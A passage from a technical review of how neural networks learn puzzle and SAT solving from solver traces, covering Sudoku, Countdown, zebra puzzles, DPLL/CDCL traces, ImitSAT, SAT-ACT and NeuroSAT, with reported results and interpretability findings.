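There is also direct evidence that traces affect answers in larger models, though it comes from answering questions about documents, not from planning. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) reports tests on four Qwen3 models that edited the trace but left the documents in place. Replacing the correct answer in the trace with a wrong one made 40% to 64% of previously correct answers wrong, while deleting a step did so for only 5% to 16%. The models evidently used the trace's content, but they may often have copied its conclusion without depending on each step before it.

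### Depth-first traces against direct solutions

Qin and colleagues' Countdown networks show another way content can matter, because the one trained on search traces inherited the weaknesses of the depth-first search it copied. The network trained on direct solutions solved most of its problems within ten attempts, including many on which the search made far more than ten mistakes.

Qin and colleagues compared the networks at equal computation, measured by the number of arithmetic operations each used. Long traces require many operations because every new token attends to all the earlier ones, and the trace-trained network could write up to 4,096 tokens. The network trained on direct solutions did better in Countdown, and the trace-trained network did better in hard Sudoku.

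The quality of the traces is one reason for the difference. The depth-first search solved about 98% of the Sudokus but only 57% of the Countdown questions used to make traces, so larger trace-trained networks kept improving in Sudoku but not in Countdown. Training on a mixture of 32 search strategies helped in Countdown, but not enough to outperform training on direct solutions.

The number of choices also matters. Countdown with four numbers takes three operations, while a hard Sudoku has about 60 empty cells. If a network gets each choice right 95% of the time, it gets three in a row right 86% of the time but 60 in a row only 5% of the time. Separate attempts therefore work well for Countdown but poorly for Sudoku, where undoing a mistake is better than starting again.

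Qin and colleagues tested this by changing the depth of both games. They joined two Countdown problems, so the player had to reach an intermediate number before the final target. The advantage of direct solutions shrank and in some cases reversed. They also filled in ten more cells of each Sudoku, which reduced the advantage of traces for the 38-million-parameter networks but had no clear effect for the 17-million-parameter ones.

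Reinforcement learning was applied only to the Countdown networks. The trace-trained network improved at every level of computation, roughly matching the direct network's performance before this training. The direct network's accuracy on its first attempt rose to just over 40%, but its answers became so similar that further attempts added little. It could already solve the problems it now got right on the first attempt if given 64 attempts, so the training had mainly made its existing solutions more likely.

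## Sudoku and zebra puzzles learned from solver steps

In the maze experiments, a network wrote a log and then gave a route, so researchers could replace the log without changing the route. In Sudoku, the log and the answer are harder to separate, because most of a solver's steps write a digit of the answer into the grid. Researchers can still change the order of the steps. A training example that lists the digits in the order the solver found them has the same content as one that lists them from left to right, so comparing networks trained on each kind shows how much the solver's order helps.

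### Candidates, forced digits and guesses

A Sudoku grid has 81 cells in nine rows, nine columns and nine 3-by-3 boxes, and every row, column and box must contain each digit from 1 to 9 once. For each empty cell, a solver keeps a candidate set, which at first contains the digits that do not yet appear in the cell's row, column or box.

Suppose the top row reads 5, 1, blank, blank, 2, 3, blank, 4, blank. It still needs 6, 7, 8 and 9, and digits elsewhere on the grid leave these candidates:

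| Stage | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 7 | Column 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 6 | 6, 7, 8 | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 6, 7, 8 |
| After writing 6 in column 3 | Filled | 7, 8 | 7, 8, 9 | 7, 8 |
| After writing 9 in column 7 | Filled | 7, 8 | Filled | 7, 8 |

The cell in column 3 is a naked single, meaning it has only one candidate, so the solver writes 6. The cell in column 7 then has three candidates, but it is the only cell in the row that can take a 9, which makes the 9 a hidden single.

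The last two cells, in columns 4 and 9, can each take 7 or 8. If nothing else on the grid is forced, the solver has to guess. It tries 7 in column 4, which forces 8 in column 9. Suppose that in row 5, the cell in column 4 could take 4 or 7 and the cell in column 9 could take 4 or 8. The guess leaves only 4 for both, and a row cannot contain two 4s, so the solver erases everything it has written since the guess and tries 8 in column 4 instead.

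Only guessing involves search. The solver deduces both kinds of single from the current grid and has to undo them only if they depend on a wrong guess.

### Three orders for the same digits

In *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with eight layers and 42 million parameters on 1.8 million Sudokus. They kept only puzzles that a solver could finish without guessing by using seven strategies familiar to human players.

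Two of these strategies, the naked single and the hidden single, fill cells, and the other five only remove candidates. In the top row above, for example, the cells in columns 4 and 9 can hold only 7 or 8 once the 6 is in place. Those two cells must use both digits, so the solver can remove 7 and 8 from the candidates for the cell in column 7. The training data leave out such eliminations and list only the row, column and digit of each cell the solver fills.

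| Order of cells in training | Cells correct | Puzzles solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | About 52% | About 1% |
| Left to right, top to bottom | 58.6% | 7.2% |
| Solver's order | 94.2% | 87.2% |
| Solver's order, beam search of width 3 | 96.1% | 91.4% |
| Solver's order, beam search of width 5 | 98.0% | 94.2% |

In a beam search of width 5, the surrounding program keeps the five most probable partial answers, extends each one, and again keeps the five most probable. This search takes place outside the network, and it ranks the answers by the network's probabilities without checking them against the rules of Sudoku.

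The same comparison on zebra puzzles gave a similar result. In these puzzles, the player uses clues to work out who lives in which house, what they drink and so on. A clue might place the beer drinker somewhere to the left of the indigo house. Shah and colleagues generated about 320,000 puzzles in symbolic form, with three to six people and three to six attributes each. The network solved 91.2% when trained in the solver's order, 79.4% in a fixed order and almost none in a random order. Shah and colleagues attribute the high fixed-order score to the many small puzzles in the set. Beam search added less than one percentage point.

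### Why the order matters

A network that fills the top row from left to right has to write the digit in column 4 right after the one in column 3. The correct digit depends on row 5, and in other puzzles it may depend on dozens of deductions across the grid. The network has a few forward passes of eight layers each to work it out. In the solver's order, each digit comes after the digits it depends on, so the network can read those in the text and only has to compute the next deduction, along with any eliminations the solver made on the way.

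The order also affects what the network can learn from each example. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's star graphs, the network learned to find paths once it wrote them backwards, which made every step a single lookup. Writing a Sudoku solution in the solver's order similarly splits the puzzle into many small problems.

Shah and colleagues tested this by telling the networks, at each step, which cell the solver would fill next, so that the networks had to supply only the digit. With these hints, the network trained in the solver's order reached 99.0%, while the network trained in random order improved by only three percentage points, to 54.6%. The random-order network had apparently failed to learn even easy deductions, perhaps because so many of its training examples were too hard.

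The second network could therefore nearly always find the digit if given a cell that was ready to fill. Most of its mistakes came from filling a cell too early, while an easier one was available. It missed easy cells more often when the deduction depended on a box, possibly because the input includes each cell's row and column but not its box. The first mistake in a puzzle tended to come early, when the grid was emptiest, and one wrong digit often led to others.

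Choosing a cell, which Shah and colleagues describe as search, only requires scanning the current grid for a cell that meets some condition. The network does not have to look ahead, and the training data contain no failed branches because the solver never guessed. Their conclusion that a network can do without full search traces like those of Lehnert and colleagues is therefore well supported only for puzzles that need no search. They acknowledge that this kind of Sudoku needs less long-term planning than problems that require backtracking.

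Some networks are more accurate when they fill in cells in a different order from the solver's. Masked diffusion models learn to fill in hidden cells in any order, so researchers can change the order without retraining the network. *Scheduling Thoughts* (2026) reports that one such model solved 62.7% of puzzles in random order, 76.6% in an order based on human solving logic, and 91.8% in an order chosen by a second, trained component. In *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026), filling in the cells where the network was most confident first gave higher accuracy than any solver-derived order tested. *On the Generation Order in GFlowNets* (2026) describes a model that learned its own order, which partly matched a solver's. A deduction that is easy for a solver may be hard for a network, so the best order probably depends on what the network can compute in one step.

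### Candidate sets in the output

A solver using these strategies has to keep track of the candidates for each empty cell. To find out whether the network does too, Shah and colleagues stopped it partway through a puzzle and had it predict a digit for every empty cell in turn. For each cell, they compared the solver's candidates with the same number of the network's highest-scoring digits. The average overlap was 93.2% with 35 cells filled and 99.4% with 75 filled.

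The researchers call this probing, although they trained no classifier and looked only at the network's output. The result is interesting because training rewarded the correct digit and included no candidate sets. But the solver supplied the size of each set, and the researchers counted only puzzles that the network went on to solve. With 75 cells filled, most sets contain a single digit, so the overlap measures little more than how often the network predicts the correct digit.

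A rule that only crosses out the digits already in a cell's row, column and box would probably score well too, so the overlap is weak evidence that the network had learned the five strategies that remove further candidates.

### Transcripts with guesses and dead ends

Shah and colleagues' solver could not finish about 37% of the 3 million puzzles in the collection they used. In *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error*, Giannoulis, Pantis and Tzamos (2025) trained the same kind of transformer on all kinds of puzzles by adding guesses to the transcripts.

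Their solver uses only two rules, naked singles and hidden singles. When neither applies, it notes this in the transcript with the number of guesses now active, guesses a digit and returns to the rules. If it reaches a contradiction, it marks a dead end in the transcript and tries another digit in the cell where it last guessed. The network writes the whole transcript itself, and its answer for each cell is the last digit it wrote there.

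They also made two changes to speed up learning. Each move became a single token, such as 136 for a 6 in row 1, column 3, which makes the text a third as long. The second change was to the loss. At the start of the example above, 6 in column 3 and 9 in column 7 are both correct next moves, but an ordinary transcript would count only one of them as correct. Giannoulis and colleagues instead used

L = −Σ ln pᵢ

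where the sum runs over all correct next moves. If the network gives each of the two moves a probability of 0.5, the loss is 1.39. If it gives one 0.9 and the other 0.1, the loss is 2.41. The loss is lowest when the network spreads its probability evenly over all the correct moves, so each example teaches it every valid next move and not just the one the solver happened to write. With or without these changes, networks eventually learned to apply the basic rules accurately, but they learned much faster with both.

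The resulting network solved 98.9% of the whole collection, compared with 67.2% for the network of Shah and colleagues. On puzzles that need no guessing by the seven strategies, the figures were 99.5% and 87.2%. (Recurrent networks designed for Sudoku solved about 92.5% of a similar set.)

Guessing is only one possible reason for the difference. Giannoulis and colleagues trained on about 96 million newly generated puzzles, using each one once, while Shah and colleagues trained on 1.8 million puzzles, using each one many times. Shah and colleagues also got their 87.2% without beam search, and their best result with it was 94.2%. Still, a network trained without any examples of guessing is at an obvious disadvantage on the whole collection.

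Even so, 67.2% is more than the 63% of puzzles that the seven-strategy solver could finish, so the earlier network must have solved some that the solver could not. It had no way of marking a guess, but it could still write a digit that was not yet certain, and when a cell has two candidates left, a random choice between them is right half the time.

### Choosing a good guess

Giannoulis and colleagues then tried a simpler procedure, in which the network applies the basic rules, makes one guess and applies the rules again. If this does not finish the puzzle, it starts over with no record of the failure. The procedure works only if the puzzle has what they call a backdoor, a single guess after which the basic rules complete the grid. Nearly all their random puzzles had one, and the network solved 99.8%.

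For this version, they trained the network only on guesses that worked. If the network gives a puzzle's backdoors a total probability of P, it needs 1/P attempts on average to pick one. For example, if there are two backdoors with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, it needs two attempts on average. They used the logarithm of 1/P as the loss. Summing a separate logarithm for each backdoor would push the network to make all of them likely, even though one is enough.

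Before each guess, the network receives 81 extra token positions, one for each cell, which it has learned to use to predict the finished grid. These positions can all attend to each other. The network can therefore use a rough solution to the whole puzzle, computed in one forward pass, when it makes its guess.

The network's median number of guesses was 1.5. Giannoulis and colleagues compared this with a player who knows the solution but fills in a randomly chosen cell, whose median was 2.3. That player always writes a correct digit, so to do better the network must have some information about which cells help solve the rest of the puzzle. It might get this through look-ahead, by working out part of what each guess leads to, or by recognizing features of useful cells, such as having many neighbours with only two candidates. Giannoulis and colleagues did not examine the activations to find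 out.

They suggest that this version beat the backtracking one because transcripts with dead ends also train a network to write wrong guesses. The fresh starts may have helped too, since an error in one attempt can't affect the next.

### How one network represents the grid

Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) looked inside a network of this type in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*. They trained the eight-layer network on 2.7 million transcripts containing naked singles, hidden singles, guesses and failed branches. It solved 97.5% of 150,000 new puzzles.

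Probes trained on the activations at the token after the last clue predicted the digit in each cell with only about 80% accuracy. At the same token, probes for whether a given digit appears in a given row, column or box were essentially perfect in the middle layers, and so were probes for each empty cell's candidates.

This makes sense because a naked single depends on rows, columns and boxes. The 6 can go in column 3 of the top row if there is no 6 in row 1, column 3 or the top-left box, wherever the other digits are in those units. The clues are still in the network's input, but the network does not seem to gather them cell by cell at this token in a form that a simple probe can read.

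The directions that the candidate probes found in the activations support this account. Suppose the direction for "3 can go in this cell" is the sum of three equal and unrelated parts, one each for the cell's row, column and box. Two cells that share only a row have one part in common, so the cosine similarity of their directions should be 1/3. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.) Two cells that share a row and a box should have a similarity of 2/3. The measured averages were about 0.33 and 0.65, and close to zero for cells that share no row, column or box.

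To test whether the network uses this information, Kniazev and Fijalkow took 300 grids and the step that followed each. For example, if the next step was a 6 in row 1, column 3, they changed the activations before it to indicate that the row, column and box already contained a 6. Changing the layer with the largest effect lowered that move's score by about 25, from an average of 16.8, and the network chose a different move in more than 99% of cases. The new move was valid on the original grid in about three-quarters of the cases.

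The large drop suggests that the network relies on these directions. The change of move is less informative, because patching the earliest layer, where the row, column and box representation had not yet reached its later form, changed the move almost as often. A control that altered unrelated directions by the same amount would make the result more convincing.

### From constraints to a forced digit

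Several attention heads in the middle layers focus on particular rows, columns or boxes. One, which attends mainly to columns 4 to 6, lowers the score for writing a digit in a column that already contains it and raises the score if the digit is missing. Kniazev and Fijalkow replaced the outputs of three such heads with their averages, one head at a time. The scores of illegal moves rose by 0.9 to 1.7 in each head's region and fell slightly in a comparison region.

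In the top row above, such heads would lower the scores of 1 to 5 because they already appear in the row, and of 7, 8 and 9 because they appear in the column or the box, leaving 6 as the highest-scoring digit for column 3. In 98.8% of more than a million naked singles, the correct digit already ranked first for its cell before the last feed-forward network.

The network still has to select which cell to fill. Kniazev and Fijalkow found 91 neurons in the last layer that do this for naked singles, with one neuron for each of 71 cells and two for each of the other ten. A neuron becomes active when its cell has exactly one candidate, and it raises the scores of all nine digits for that cell by about the same amount. The correct digit still scores higher than the other eight, and it now also scores higher than the moves in other cells.

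They tested this on 1,000 grids with two naked singles. Removing the neurons for the cell that the network was about to fill lowered the probability of the correct move by 0.59 on average and slightly raised the score of the other naked single. So these neurons affect which cell the network fills but have little influence on which digit it picks. Shah and colleagues used hints to separate the same two tasks, and found that choosing the cell was harder.

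For naked singles, the network applies the same rule as the solver, but it checks all the cells in parallel instead of one after another. Each value follows from the current grid, so there are no alternatives to try.

### What remains unexplained about guessing

Kniazev and Fijalkow did not analyse how the network chooses its guesses or how it returns from a failed branch. Their account of the last layer also leaves out hidden singles. The network must be able to guess, because it solved almost all of the puzzles, and more than a third of those in the same collection cannot be solved even with the seven strategies. But they do not report how often its first guess was right, so that it never had to go back.

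The network gains little from looking ahead when it guesses, because the solver that generated its training data picks a random cell among those with the fewest candidates and tries the digits in random order. The network imitates this solver best by counting candidates and spreading probability evenly, even if it could tell which digit would work. Training on backdoors, by contrast, rewards guesses that succeed.

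After a branch fails, the network has to treat the cells filled in along that branch as empty again. In the example, these include two cells in the top row, where the solver wrote a 7 and an 8 after its wrong guess, and both digits are still in the text. Kniazev and Fijalkow applied their probes throughout whole transcripts and found that the middle layers kept an accurate record of each row, column and box. However, they grouped the results by the number of empty cells and did not separate the steps just after a dead end. Probing for the abandoned 7 and 8 at those steps would show whether the network restores the earlier grid.

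Experiments on other problems give some reason to doubt that it always does. In *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on backtracking transcripts for tasks such as colouring graphs. Whether to backtrack should depend only on the current state, but the networks sometimes made different decisions in the same state when they had reached it by different routes. When Phua and colleagues blocked attention to earlier steps and supplied the current state in full, the decisions became identical.

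## Boolean satisfiability learned from solver trajectories

Unlike a backtracking Sudoku solver, most modern solvers for Boolean satisfiability (SAT) record why a guess failed so they don't repeat the mistake elsewhere in the search. Some networks trained on SAT solvers' runs write out the whole search themselves, while others only suggest guesses to an ordinary solver.

### Guesses, forced values and learned clauses

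The SAT problem is to decide whether a formula can be made true by setting each variable to true or false. Solvers usually take the formula as a list of clauses. A clause is a set of literals joined by "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. The formula is true when every clause has at least one true literal. In 3-SAT, no clause has more than three literals. Even this version is NP-complete, and most computer scientists believe no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the formula.

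Take a formula with four clauses:

1. a or b
2. a or not b
3. not a or c
4. not a or not c or d

Suppose a solver guesses that a is false. Clause 1 can then be true only if b is true, so the solver sets b to true. This step, making a clause's last literal true when all the others are false, is called unit propagation. Both literals of clause 2 are now false, so the solver has a conflict.

DPLL, an algorithm named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, undoes the guess and tries the opposite value. Once a is true, clause 3 forces c to be true, and clause 4 then forces d to be true. All four clauses now hold, whatever the value of b.

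Conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) also works out what caused the conflict. Clauses 1 and 2 cannot both hold if a is false, because one then requires b to be true and the other requires b to be false. The solver therefore adds the clause "a" to the formula.

Here both algorithms set a to true next, but they differ on larger formulas. Suppose the solver had guessed values for e, f and g before it guessed a. DPLL would keep a true only while those three guesses stood. If it later changed its guess for g, it might set a to false again and reach the same conflict. CDCL's learned clause does not mention e, f or g, so CDCL jumps back past all three guesses and sets a to true permanently.

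A network could be trained on the formula followed by the left-hand column of this table:

| Trace of the CDCL run | Reason |
| --- | --- |
| Guess not a | Nothing is forced yet |
| Force b | Clause 1 |
| Conflict | Clause 2 |
| Learn a | Clauses 1 and 2 together |
| Force a | The learned clause |
| Force c | Clause 3 |
| Force d | Clause 4 |
| SAT | Every clause has a true literal |

In a DPLL trace, "backtrack" would replace the learned clause. Answer-only training would keep just the last line, a single bit of information per formula. (NeuroSAT, an earlier network, learned from that bit alone.)

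### A solver built into a transformer's weights

Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) proved in *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* that a transformer can decide 3-SAT by writing out a DPLL-style search. For any limits on the number of variables, p, and the number of clauses, they show how to choose the weights of a seven-layer transformer so that it always ends with the right answer, SAT or UNSAT. The number of weights grows with p².

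The construction relies on counting the non-false literals in each clause. A count of zero means a conflict, and a count of one means the remaining literal must be true if it has no value yet. In the example, the counts after guessing that a is false are 1, 1, 2 and 3. Once b is true, they become 1, 0, 2 and 3, and the zero shows the conflict in clause 2.

A transformer can compute these counts as dot products. Each clause becomes a vector with two entries per variable, one for the variable and one for its negation. In the order a, b, c, d, not a, not b, not c, not d, clause 2 is

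(1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0)

and the literals that are not false, when a is false and b is true, are

(0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1).

Their dot product is 0. Attention takes dot products between one position and all the earlier ones, so a single head can compare the current assignment with every clause at once. The network then picks its next token by applying a list of rules in order of priority. For example, it writes "SAT" if every clause has a true literal, and backtracks if there is a conflict and a guess to undo.

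Each forward pass thus checks the whole formula in parallel, much as the Sudoku network that Kniazev and Fijalkow examined checks every cell for a naked single. The guesses and backtracking still happen one after another in the text. The proof's worst-case bound is p · 2^(p+1) tokens for p variables, or about 42 million for 20 variables.

To test the construction, Pan and colleagues wrote a tool that compiles array-processing code into transformer weights. The compiled network, built for formulas with up to 20 variables and 88 clauses, gave the right answer for all 102,000 test formulas. Its traces never exceeded 8p · 2^(0.08p) tokens for p variables, which is about 485 for 20 variables, because forced values ruled out most possible guesses.

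The test formulas were chosen to prevent a shortcut. A random 3-SAT formula with few clauses per variable nearly always has a solution, and one with many nearly never does, so a network could score well just by counting clauses and variables. All the test formulas had close to 4.26 clauses per variable, where the outcome is hardest to predict. In one of the three test sets, the formulas came in pairs that differed in a single literal, with one formula satisfiable and the other not.

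### Training on the same kind of trace

Pan and colleagues next trained ordinary transformers, with 70 or 160 million parameters, on traces in the same format. Each training set had 500,000 formulas, with either 6 to 10 or 11 to 15 variables. The formulas were of three kinds: the near-identical pairs, unpaired random formulas, and skewed formulas in which some literals were more common than others.

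They scored both the answer and the trace. A trace counted as valid only if every token was a legal DPLL step, though the network could choose its own guesses. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the networks.

| Variables | Test formulas | Correct answers | Valid traces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6–10 | Same kind as in training | 99.9–100% | 97.7–99.0% |
| 6–10 | Another kind | 99.96–100% | 88.7–99.4% |
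| 11–15 | Same kind as in training | 99.5–99.8% | 91.5–98.7% |
| 11–15 | Another kind | 99.1–99.9% | 86.1–98.6% |

Changing the kind of formula hardly affected the accuracy of the answers, but it had more effect on the validity of the traces, especially for networks trained on skewed formulas. In the worst case, the network gave the right answer for 99.8% of the formulas but wrote a valid trace for only 86.1%. In about 14% of cases, it reached the right answer despite at least one illegal step. Some of these steps may have been harmless, such as writing a value as forced when it was only a good guess.

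The high share of valid traces is good evidence that the networks learned the written procedure for formulas of the sizes seen in training. But accuracy fell steeply on formulas with more variables.

This failure may be due to the length of the formulas, which are longer than any in training. A formula with 20 variables takes up to 352 tokens, while one with 15 variables, the most in training, took at most 264. The networks therefore had to attend to positions they had never used, which transformers often do badly whatever the task. Unfamiliar variable names cannot be the cause, because Pan and colleagues renumbered the variables at random during training so that the networks saw every name up to 20. Lack of space is also an unlikely cause, because a trace as long as the compiled network's longest would just fit after the formula.

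Pan and colleagues see the failure as consistent with their theorem, in which a larger formula needs a larger network, but this does not explain the errors at 16 to 20 variables. The compiled network handles 20 variables with seven layers, while the larger of the two trained networks had 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, far more than the 40 entries needed to describe a clause. The two designs differ in some details, such as how they encode positions, so the proof does not apply exactly to the trained networks. Still, it is likely that suitable weights existed and training did not find them.

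A proof of this kind shows that good weights exist, but training only favours weights that do well on the training data. Many sets of weights could produce correct traces for formulas with up to 10 variables, and the training loss does not distinguish those that would also work for 20 from the rest.

The compiled network shows how a network can learn the right procedure in a form that works only at familiar sizes. Attention never puts all its weight on one clause, and a scaling factor controls how sharply it focuses. The compiled network made no mistakes on the paired formulas when this factor was 17.5 or higher, but at lower values it made more mistakes as the number of variables grew. A trained network that focused just sharply enough for 10 variables would have little to gain during training from focusing more sharply, and would then fail on larger formulas. This may not be what went wrong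 in the trained networks.

### Suggesting guesses to a solver

Writing out the whole search is demanding because one wrong step can produce a wrong answer. ImitSAT, the network in *Boolean Satisfiability via Imitation Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), only suggests the first few guesses to a CDCL solver, which does everything else.

Solvers normally choose guesses with a heuristic. The best-known one, VSIDS, gives each variable a score that rises when the variable appears in a learned clause and fades over time, so the solver concentrates on variables involved in recent conflicts. MiniSat, a small and widely used CDCL solver, spends only about 2% of its running time choosing guesses and about 89% on unit propagation, much of it in branches that it later abandons. Better guesses can therefore save far more time than it takes to choose them.

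To obtain training data, Zhang and colleagues recorded MiniSat's runs and deleted whatever the solver later undid. They call the remainder a KeyTrace. In the example above, the false guess for a, the forced value of b and the conflict all disappear, which leaves

decide a; force c; force d.

(MiniSat would also give *b* a value before stopping.) The KeyTrace records *a* as a decision, although in the original run the solver set it to true only because of the conflict.

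When Zhang and colleagues replayed KeyTraces on the same formulas, MiniSat met almost no conflicts. For formulas with 61 to 100 variables, the average number of propagations fell from 1,475 to 63. This is unsurprising, since a KeyTrace contains the decisions that led to a solution.

They trained a transformer on 4.7 million formulas. It receives the formula and the surviving part of the trace so far, and outputs a variable with a value, such as "a true". Its input never includes the failed branches, so it has to predict the result of a search without a record of how the solver reached it. The data are therefore more like answer-only training data than like the traces of Pan and colleagues.

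The solver uses the network for its first three or five decisions and then switches to VSIDS. If the network suggests a variable that already has a value, VSIDS chooses instead. The solver still handles propagation, conflicts, learned clauses and backtracking, so a bad suggestion can slow the search but can't make the answer wrong.

The table compares MiniSat with and without three suggestions. Propagation figures are median percentages of the number MiniSat needs alone, and times are totals for 50 of the hardest test formulas in each range.

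| Variables | Propagations, KeyTrace replayed | Propagations, ImitSAT | Time, MiniSat alone | Time, ImitSAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16–30 | 39% | 83% | 0.53 s | 0.85 s |
| 31–60 | 21% | 75% | 2.54 s | 2.70 s |
| 61–100 | 10% | 78% | 6.44 s | 6.11 s |

The network typically reduced propagations by about a fifth, but running it takes time, so the solver was faster only on the largest formulas, by 5%. The timings come from a version of MiniSat written in Python. The usual C++ version is much faster, so running the network would take up a larger share of the total time.

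The network's suggestions help most at the start of the search. On formulas with 100 variables, three initial suggestions reduced propagations to 76% of the normal number, compared with 87% when the solver first made three decisions of its own. VSIDS has no conflicts to use at the start, so a network trained on many other formulas has its greatest advantage then.

### What the smaller job requires

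A network that always predicted the first decisions of a KeyTrace correctly would have to compute much of the solution before any search. ImitSAT is far from this. On the largest formulas it needs 78% of MiniSat's propagations, whereas the replayed KeyTrace needs 10%. Part of the gap arises because the network makes only the first three decisions, but letting it make five raised ImitSAT's figure slightly, to 80%.

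Simple features of the formula may be enough to explain ImitSAT's gain. Zhang and colleagues built each training formula around a hidden solution to guarantee that it had one. In the simplest method, a clause's three literals can take any of seven combinations of true and false under the hidden solution, since only "all false" is excluded. A given literal is true in four of the seven. A variable that is true in the hidden solution will therefore appear more often without "not" than with it, so counting how often it appears each way gives a reasonable guess at its value. Comparing ImitSAT with this counting method would show how much more it has learned.

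Some of its results on other formulas suggest that it has learned more. Without further training, it reduced propagations to 30% on a family of parity problems and to 42% on PRET, a family of unsatisfiable formulas, which have no hidden assignment to detect. On two other families, three suggestions made no difference to the median. These tests are small, though. All the reported success rates for PRET are multiples of 25%, which suggests that it contained only about four formulas.

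ImitSAT's success is also weaker evidence that the network searches, because the program around it does the searching and the network could do well using only heuristics. The networks of Pan and colleagues had to write the guesses, the forced values and the backtracking, and a correct trace of these is itself a search. ImitSAT's role is closer to that of AlphaZero's policy network, which suggests moves for a tree search to examine.

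### Copying decisions or comparing their outcomes

A KeyTrace shows which decisions survived in one run, but not whether another decision would have been better. In *SAT-ACT*, Sun, Tao and colleagues (2026) test the alternatives by stopping CaDiCaL, a modern CDCL solver, just before a decision and trying both values of up to eight variables. For each of these choices, up to 16 in total, they restore the same point in the search, force that one decision and let the solver continue by itself.

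They then compare the choices in pairs. A choice is better if its run finishes within a fixed budget and the other's does not. If both finish, the better choice is the one that needs no more conflicts, propagations, decisions or restarts than the other, and fewer of at least one. A third rule favours choices after which the solver finishes most directly. If one run has fewer conflicts but more propagations, and no other rule separates them, the pair stays unranked. In the three families of formulas they used, these rules ranked 71% to 79% of the pairs.

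The network, which passes messages between literals and the clauses that contain them, gives every possible decision a score. For each ranked pair, the loss is

ln(1 + e^(−Δ))

where Δ is the score of the better choice minus that of the worse one. If the better choice scores 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. The test runs are needed only for training. During solving, the network makes its suggestions without trying out the alternatives.

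Sun and colleagues also trained the same network to copy the decision CaDiCaL's own heuristic made at each point. The table shows how much each version changed the total number of propagations with five suggestions per formula. SR formulas are random, while CA and PS formulas imitate structures found in practical problems. In CA formulas, variables form clusters, and in PS formulas, some variables appear much more often than others.

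| Training target | SR | CA | PS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solver's decisions | −31.9% | −5.4% | −13.4% |
| Outcomes | −40.3% | −18.1% | −34.2% |
| Outcomes and all solver's decisions | −40.0% | −13.6% | −30.9% |
| Outcomes, and solver's decisions that no tested choice beat | −41.6% | −18.6% | −42.4% |

Learning from outcomes worked better in every family. Adding the solver's decisions indiscriminately made the results worse, presumably because the network also copied the solver's mistakes. In chess, Ruoss and colleagues similarly found that networks trained on the value of each move outperformed those trained only on the best move.

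A network trained to copy CaDiCaL's heuristic can improve on it, probably because the heuristic depends on scores that build up through conflicts, while the network's input contains no such scores. To copy decisions made late in a search, the network has to predict from the formula which variables will matter. It can use these predictions at the first decision, before any conflicts have occurred. Once the search is under way, the network has less information than the heuristic.

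This comparison used the solver's decisions as it made them, including those it later undid, so it does not show that outcomes are better targets than KeyTraces. Sun and colleagues also ran ImitSAT on the same formulas, where it changed total propagations by between −2.2% and +2.8%. Zhang and colleagues had reported a median reduction of about a quarter or more when they connected it to CaDiCaL on random 3-SAT. The new formulas had up to 200 variables, twice the maximum in ImitSAT's original training. If Sun and colleagues used the original network, this is another failure to generalize to larger formulas, although many of the formulas also had an unfamiliar structure. They suggest that ImitSAT handles long sequences poorly. Their own network takes the formula as a graph, so its design may explain the difference as much as its training targets do.

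Other training targets can also work well. NeuroCore, a network trained to predict which variables belong to a contradictory part of the formula, reduced propagations by 39.3% on SR, almost as much as SAT-ACT. In *Learning How to Cube*, Erata, Kouteili and colleagues (2026) combine short solver runs with a language model's written reasoning to teach a smaller language model how to split hard formulas into parts.

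The gains are much smaller on practical problems. Sun and colleagues trained a separate version for the 1,200 formulas from the SAT Competitions of 2023 to 2025. CaDiCaL solved 768 of them on its own and 773 with the network's help. The average time, with unsolved formulas counted at twice the time limit, fell by 0.5% to 2.8%, depending on the competition year. With the network, the solver proved nine more formulas unsatisfiable but found solutions for four fewer. Differences this small could be due to chance, since changing a few early decisions can make a solver much faster or slower on a single formula.

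## Networks that repeat their computation before answering

A network can compute for longer without writing down its steps by running the same layers many times on an internal state before answering. Internal search is more plausible in such a network than in an ordinary transformer, even if the training data contain no search steps, because the repeated layers share parameters and could reuse one evaluation function.

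### NeuroSAT

*Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (Selsam, Lamm and colleagues, 2018) introduced NeuroSAT, an early network of this kind. It keeps a vector for every clause and every literal of a formula. In each round, it updates each clause's vector with messages from the clause's literals, then each literal's vector with messages from the clauses that contain it and from the opposite literal. After 26 rounds, the network computes a vote from each literal's vector, and the average vote determines whether it answers "satisfiable".

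The training formulas had 10 to 40 variables and came in near-identical pairs, like some of those that Pan and colleagues used later. The solver MiniSat provided a single bit for each formula, indicating whether it was satisfiable. NeuroSAT correctly classified 85% of new formulas with 40 variables. Its accuracy was 96% on the unsatisfiable formulas and 73% on the satisfiable ones.

In a typical successful run on a satisfiable formula, nearly all the literals vote weakly for "unsatisfiable" for many rounds. Then, within a few rounds, they switch to voting strongly for "satisfiable", and their vectors separate into two clusters. Selsam and colleagues set the literals in one cluster to true and those in the other to false, then tried the reverse. No training example had included a solution, but this method gave a correct one for 70% of the satisfiable formulas, so the network evidently answers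 "satisfiable" because it has found a solution.

Running NeuroSAT for longer also let it solve larger formulas. With 200 variables, it solved under 10% of the satisfiable formulas in 26 rounds and 25% in four times as many rounds. The transformers that Pan and colleagues trained on written traces, by contrast, became much less accurate when formulas grew from 15 to 20 variables. NeuroSAT's design gives it an advantage, because its parameters describe only how to update a literal or clause from its neighbours, and that rule is the same for formulas of any size. It also solved 85% of 4,888 satisfiable formulas that encoded other problems, such as colouring graphs.

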